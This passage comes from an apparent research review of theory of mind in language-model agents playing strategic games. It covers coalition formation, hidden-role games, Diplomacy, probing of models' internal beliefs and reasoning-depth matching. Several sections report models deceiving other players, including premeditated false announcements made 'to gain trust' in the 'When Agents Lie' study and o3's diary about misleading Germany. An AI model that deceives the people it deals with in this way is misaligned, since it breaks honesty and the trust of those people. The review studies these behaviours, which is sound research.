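which the members share equally. The second term is the cost of coordination. Guo and colleagues give an example with three agents, each strongest at a different skill. The first row below applies their formula to one agent alone.

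| Group | Average ability | Cost | Value of the group | Value per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 alone | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Agents 1 and 2 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| All three | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Guo and colleagues use the example to show that a pair can be better than a larger group. But each agent does best alone, so the only stable arrangement is no alliance. The formula has this problem whatever the agents' abilities, because a group's ability can't exceed the sum of its members' separate abilities, while its cost is always more than the sum of their separate costs. Somebody would therefore always gain by leaving.

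The experiments used GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 in 2,400 episodes. With ordinary prompts, 41.8% of the arrangements were stable. Asking the models to reason step by step raised this to 58.4%. A prompt called Coalition-of-Thought, which takes an agent through five steps for comparing groups, raised it to 73.2%.

These figures depend on which groups the agents said they preferred. Guo and colleagues point out that an agent that consistently prefers a poor group can still contribute to a stable arrangement. The prompt may therefore have made the agents more consistent without helping them choose better partners. The agents also had no reason to fear betrayal, and they had nothing to bargain over because the shares were equal.

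### Choosing allies and hiding from enemies

These games test different parts of what a Diplomacy player does.

| Game | Do players choose their allies? | Main social skill |
|---|---|---|
| So Long Sucker with talk | Yes, and they can change at any time | Gaining help and leaving an alliance at the right moment |
| Elimination Game | Yes, through private talks and votes | Keeping allies, then betraying them without losing the jury |
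| Blood on the Clocktower, evil side | No | Concealment and teamwork |
| Blood on the Clocktower, good side | No, but they choose whom to trust | Finding teammates and detecting lies |
| TASMAN | They choose whose proposals to support | Compromising despite a spoiler |
| Guo and colleagues' groups | Yes | Comparing possible partners |

So Long Sucker and the Elimination Game are the most like Diplomacy, because a partner can be sincere at first and later have good reason to betray an ally. In Clocktower, the evil players never have to consider whether their teammates would gain by switching sides.

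Other hidden-role games are also mainly about concealment and detection. In *Who's the Impostor?*, Fu ran 90,720 games in which three players received the same secret word and a fourth received a related one. Models better at identifying the impostor tended to get better results, but the link was not statistically significant (r ≈ 0.61, p = 0.17). A player's position in the network of votes was a much stronger guide to its influence, so in this game too, spotting a liar was different from getting others to act on it.

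A model can win a hidden-role game without deceiving anybody, since its opponents may play badly. In AmongUs-X, a test based on Among Us that covers more than 8,700 games, Mirakhor (2026) therefore asks agents what they believe at fixed points in their discussions. Researchers can then check whether a lie changed anyone's mind.

Two of the weaknesses seen in Diplomacy recur in these games. Some models lose track of the state of play, which makes them unreliable partners even when they try to cooperate. Models also fail to act together on what they know about other players, as when they let a person win at So Long Sucker or helped a spoiler they had already identified. As in Diplomacy, they can also invent plausible lies and, when the rules give them a common goal, carry out a plan together.

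The Clocktower results show these strengths improving quickly in 2026, but in that game the rules fix the teams. The tests in which models had to choose allies who might desert them used older or smaller models, so they can't show whether the newest models have become equally good at keeping an alliance.

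## Do these agents have a theory of mind?

Winning can't show whether a program has a theory of mind, because good tactics or well-learned habits can produce the same results. The answer also depends on how researchers define the term. Some look inside the program for beliefs about other minds, while others look only at its behavior.

### What would count as theory of mind

Cuzzolin holds that a theory of mind must explain why people act as they do, as well as predict what they will do. Pattern recognition can predict people's actions but can't give the reasons for them. The best argument for this view concerns unusual situations. Suppose France is about to attack England because it wrongly believes that England has made a deal with Germany. A program that has seen many attacks might predict this one from the position of the armies. But only a program that represents France's mistake has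 grounds to predict that telling France the truth would stop the attack. Cuzzolin concedes that it is unclear how a theory of mind can cope with unusual situations if the theory comes from observation.

*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) uses a less demanding definition, under which a player has *functional* theory of mind if it behaves as though it models what others know and want, updates those models, and uses them to make decisions. *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that a definition should describe the problem an ability solves without specifying the method. A program that learns directly which actions work best can, in principle, behave exactly like one that first builds a model of the other player. People also judge one another by behaviour, and behaviour was the only evidence Premack and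 Woodruff had for judging Sarah the chimpanzee.

Sceptics accept that learned patterns may be enough to play well, but deny that this is theory of mind. The debate began with written tests. Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-4 solved 75% of a set of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman then found that performance collapsed after trivial changes to such tasks. According to Pechon-Elkins and Chun, this suggested pattern matching. Small changes should matter less to a model that works out what a character believes. *ToMBench* (2024) compares success through pattern matching to that of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to people's body language.

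### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Riemer and colleagues distinguish two abilities that most tests do not separate. They use *literal theory of mind* for the ability to predict what another agent will do and *functional theory of mind* for the ability to adapt to that agent. Researchers rarely test the two separately in people because they assume that a person who can predict a partner will use the prediction.

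Riemer and colleagues had language models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that always made the same move, and asked each model to predict the partner's next move. A win was worth 1 point and a loss −1, so a perfect player would earn 1 point per round and a random player would average 0. *Regret* is the gap between a player's score and the best possible score.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
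|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled, 32 billion parameters | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Llama 2 almost always predicted its partner's next move correctly but still played little better than at random. Missing information doesn't explain this, because a newer model, Llama 3, still had a regret of 0.24 when Riemer and colleagues told it what its partner was about to play. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls this the "knowing-doing gap".

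The DeepSeek model, which had learned step-by-step reasoning, had the opposite problem: it played almost perfectly but predicted badly. It also adapted less well than its low regret suggests. Its regret rose to 0.91 against a partner that responded to earlier moves.

The last row of the table shows a weakness in the functional definition. The simple learning program records only which moves have worked well and how often its partner has made each one. It doesn't represent its partner's beliefs, so De Weerd and colleagues would call it a zero-order player, yet it adapts better than most of the language models. The test can therefore detect a failure to adapt, but a player can pass it without reasoning about another mind.

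Tests of behaviour can also pick up habits unrelated to the opponent. Pechon-Elkins and Chun studied bluffing in a game where players make claims about a hidden number. Rewording the instructions raised GPT-4o mini's bluffing rate from 8% to at least 65%, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59%. A fixed bluffing rate for each model predicted new choices at least as well as any of the game-theoretic strategies they tried. They also had to correct their first results because their software had replaced some models' empty answers with fixed moves and scored these as the models' choices.

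### What a model's internal activity contains

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for beliefs inside three models: Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, Qwen3 with 32 billion and gpt-oss with 20 billion. The models played three kinds of game:

- In repeated matrix games, two players each choose A or B, and a table gives the points for each combination. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability that the model has to work out.
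- In a simplified form of poker, three players each hold one hidden card from a deck of 20.
- In The Chameleon, three players know a secret word and a fourth, the Chameleon, doesn't. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then everybody votes on who the Chameleon is.

A language model represents text internally as lists of numbers. Sobotka and colleagues recorded these numbers just before the model chose its move and trained a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the numbers, to estimate the hidden fact. For the matrix games, they collected 4,000 examples and kept a fifth for testing. They also asked the model the same question in words.

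The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers for four of the five hidden facts, including the opponent's strategy, the opponent's card and the identity of the Chameleon. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers had to use a cruder method. For some facts, they also checked that the probe wasn't doing the reasoning itself. A similar formula given only the raw history and payoffs did no better than chance at identifying the opponent's type, so the model must have done some of the reasoning.

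These internal estimates were fragile. When the model had to choose between two possible types of opponent, the probes for the larger models were right more than 75% of the time if each type had one fixed strategy. Accuracy fell below 65% when each type used different strategies in "red" and "blue" rounds.

The models also became worse at learning from new evidence as a game went on. In the earlier example, England is either loyal and keeps 90% of its promises, or an opportunist and keeps 30%. Each kept promise should triple the odds that England is loyal, so three kept promises turn even odds into 27 to 1, or 96%. A player whose updates are half as large on a logarithmic scale multiplies the odds by only √3 each time and reaches 84%. Sobotka and colleagues found that the models under-reacted in this way in later rounds. The correlation between the models' internal updates and the correct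 ones also fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the matrix games and by the third turn of the other two games.

### Why good estimates led to poor moves

A model can contain an accurate estimate of its opponent without using it. Sobotka and colleagues tested this by shifting the model's internal activity towards a different belief about the opponent. If the model uses its belief to choose, its actions should change to suit the new belief. In the matrix games, they changed in that direction in about 70% of trials (chance is 50%). In poker, gpt-oss was at about chance level.

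The researchers also calculated that choosing the best reply to its own internal estimate would have raised each model's expected score in about 95% of matrix games. That figure includes small gains, since any chance of picking the worse action lowers a model's expected score, but the overall loss was large. Llama achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random play, and acting on its internal estimate would have raised this to about 97.5%. All three models could also have scored higher by acting on their stated beliefs.

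Some of this failure has little to do with reasoning about other minds. The payoffs were random, so in about half of these games one action is better whatever the opponent does. A model that picks the wrong action in those games has misread or ignored the payoffs. Llama also favoured the action labelled A, even after the researchers swapped the labels. It often chose A with a probability above 90% when A was the best reply, but was much less reliable when the best reply was B.

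Newer models did better. Sobotka and colleagues couldn't examine the internal workings of GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, but they compared its moves with its stated beliefs. Acting on those beliefs would have raised its expected score in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before choosing, mostly lost the preference for particular letters. All three models are weaker than the best of late 2026, so the gap between stated beliefs and moves may have narrowed further.

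For Diplomacy, the main lesson is that a model can judge another player correctly without being able to act on that judgment, as in TASMAN, where agents identified the spoiler but still failed to reach a deal. The experiment provides less evidence about nested beliefs. An opponent's card isn't a mental state, and a fixed probability of playing A needn't involve one. The Chameleon's identity comes closest to a mental state because it determines what a player knows. None of the probes tested for what an opponent believed about the model.

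### Matching a partner's depth of reasoning

Nested beliefs can also do harm if a player uses the wrong number of layers. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares this to two drivers who meet on a narrow road and swerve to the same side.

Their simplest game has the same structure. Two agents each choose A or B without talking, and both score 5 points if their choices differ. Suppose they have both just chosen A. A zero-order agent responds to the last round by switching to B. A first-order agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays with A. A second-order agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches. Two first-order agents therefore both stay and score nothing, while a first-order agent paired with a zero-order or second-order agent scores 5 points.

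Mu and colleagues built language-model agents with fixed orders of theory of mind and tested them in pairs. In one game, each agent could see its partner's previous choice. The partners also had to pass each other in a small maze and cook soup together in a version of the video game Overcooked.

| Orders of the two agents | Points in the A-or-B game (maximum 75) | Steps to finish the maze (limit 30) | Steps to finish in Overcooked (limit 100) |
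|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 23.4 | 96.4 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 29.7 | 83.5 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 28.2 | 95.0 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 6.0 | 44.2 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 6.1 | 48.9 |

The pairs whose theory-of-mind orders differed by one did far better in every task. Deeper reasoning did not help by itself. In the A-or-B game, a second-order agent makes the same choices as a zero-order one, so an observer couldn't tell from its moves that it was thinking about its partner.

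Mu and colleagues then built an agent that adapts how deeply it reasons about its partner. It models a zero-order, first-order and second-order partner, and predicts what each would do next. After every move it counts the wrong predictions from each model, and in one version it then relies on the model with the fewest. They report that the agent coordinated well with different kinds of partner.

Unlike fixed-depth agents, this agent estimates how its partner thinks and revises that estimate. But both agents in these tasks had the same goal, whereas in Diplomacy, England might play simply for several turns so that France underestimates it. The agents also couldn't talk, and a single message about who would choose A would have solved their problem.

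### Lies planned in advance

A deliberate lie is one of the clearest uses of a belief about a belief, because the liar wants the listener to believe something false. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick for plans to deceive. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced what it would do, saw everyone's announcements, and then acted. After seeing the results, it gave each of the others a trust score.

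Shi and colleagues counted an announcement as broken if the agent then did something else, and called the break premeditated if the announcement had also differed from the agent's private plan. The results were very different in two of the games, the Diner's Dilemma and the Volunteer's Dilemma. In the Diner's Dilemma, the agents split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive dish. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, every agent loses 5 points if nobody volunteers. If somebody does, each agent that didn't volunteer gains 1 point.

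| Model (groups of five copies) | Diner's: announcements broken | Diner's: share of breaks planned | Volunteer's: announcements broken | Volunteer's: share of breaks planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.7% | 99.9% | 29.2% | 4.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.7% | 98% | 61.9% | 44% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98.4% | 99.8% | 65.7% | 87% |

Across all six games, about 79% of the broken announcements in groups of identical models were premeditated. Unplanned breaks were more common than planned ones in only four of the 18 combinations of model and game.

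These figures are good evidence that the models can announce one thing while planning another, but weaker evidence of how often they would do so unprompted. The instructions asked each agent what it planned to do and, separately, what it would say, which may suggest that the two could differ. The software also showed the plan to the model again before the model acted, so it may simply have followed its own text. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a written plan may not reflect the process that produced the action.

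An agent that plans a false announcement isn't always trying to exploit anyone. In the Diner's Dilemma, the Llama agents usually announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. They averaged 2.99 points each, compared with 2.00 for the GPT-5.2 agents, who ordered the expensive dish every time. To count as a lie based on theory of mind, a plan should also include what the liar wants others to believe and why. In one example from the published prompts that meets this standard, the agent plans to announce the cheap dish "to gain trust" and then order the expensive one.

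When an agent breaks a promise it had planned to keep, that can also depend on reading other players. An agent that meant to volunteer may change its mind after three others promise to volunteer. It has responded to the other players, perhaps more than an agent that carries out its plan regardless of what anyone announces.

The Diner's Dilemma tested whether models could adapt to being lied to. When Shi and colleagues put one Llama agent among four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 points per round, while each Claude agent averaged 2.62. Llama kept responding to the other agents' promises to order the cheap dish, and the gap lasted all ten rounds even though Llama saw who had lied after each round. In a group with three GPT-5.2 agents, however, two Llama agents averaged 2.85 points more than their GPT-5.2 partners.

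### Cicero's predictions and o3's diary

Cicero's separate prediction for each rival is a narrow but real model of what that player knows. As in the Sally test, the other player's information stays separate from the facts. Cicero also acts on these predictions, which the models in Sobotka and colleagues' matrix games often failed to do.

Cicero comes closest to having a belief about a belief when it estimates what France expects it to do. But it estimates only the orders France expects, not what France thinks Cicero wants or knows. Cicero's designers also fixed the depth of this reasoning, so it can't discover that one player thinks further ahead than another. Mu and colleagues' agent tries to discover such differences.

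Cicero therefore meets much of the functional definition, since it adapts to what each player has been told. It falls short of Cuzzolin's standard because it predicts moves without giving the reasons behind them. If Cicero predicts an 80% chance that France will attack, the number doesn't show whether France is frightened, greedy or mistaken, and only a frightened France might respond to reassurance.

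A language model's diary can contain reasons. If o3's entry about misleading Germany meant that Germany was wrong about o3's intentions, the entry describes a second-order belief, which Cicero has no place to store.

o3 was trained on many stories about schemers, so it may be able to write like one without using the diary to decide its moves. But the harness puts the diary back into the prompt, so the entry could affect later orders. Sobotka and colleagues found that models responded more strongly to a belief written in the prompt than to the same belief in their internal activity, but this didn't consistently improve their scores. The sacrifice in Blood on the Clocktower is harder to explain as a style of writing, because Alex's suggestion made sense only as a way to change what the good players believed about Harper.

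### How to test whether the model of others matters

Existing experiments with Cicero don't isolate the effect of its model of other players. The version that sent no messages and ignored those it received could neither make agreements nor learn from what other players said. A better test would keep Cicero's tactics and conversations fixed and change only how it predicts one rival, such as France.

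| Version | What Cicero uses to predict France | What worse results would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The board and its messages with France | – |
| No conversation | The board alone | Messages help Cicero predict France |
| Wrong conversation | The board and messages from a similar position in another game | What the messages say matters |
| Shared knowledge | The board and all of Cicero's messages with everybody | It helps to track what France doesn't know |
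| Known plan | The normal information, but with France expecting Cicero's real orders | It helps to track what France expects of Cicero |

The "shared knowledge" version is the most informative because it loses only the separation between what France knows and what Cicero knows. It can still use patterns in conversation. If Cicero did worse without conversation but just as well with shared knowledge, its success would come from patterns in what people say, and tracking false beliefs would add nothing.

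Researchers could start with single turns from recorded games, choosing positions where Cicero had told France one thing and Austria another. Each version would read the same messages and choose orders with the same search and value function. Researchers could then compare each version's predictions with the orders France actually gave, and score the version's own orders against them. Whole games would be a stronger test but would require much more play. Diplodocus-High's average over 50 games had a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which implies a standard deviation of about 28 points for single games (4 × √50). With that much variation, reliably detecting a difference of five points would take roughly 500 games with each version.

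The same approach would work for a language model, but deleting the whole diary would remove tactical plans too. Researchers should instead change one belief at a time. They could replace "Germany trusts my promise" with "Germany suspects my promise", keep everything else the same, and ask for orders many times. If the belief affects its orders, the model should prepare for a German defence more often after the change. Even irrelevant changes of wording can alter a model's behaviour, so the researchers would also need to make an equally small edit unrelated to Germany's beliefs and check that it has less effect.
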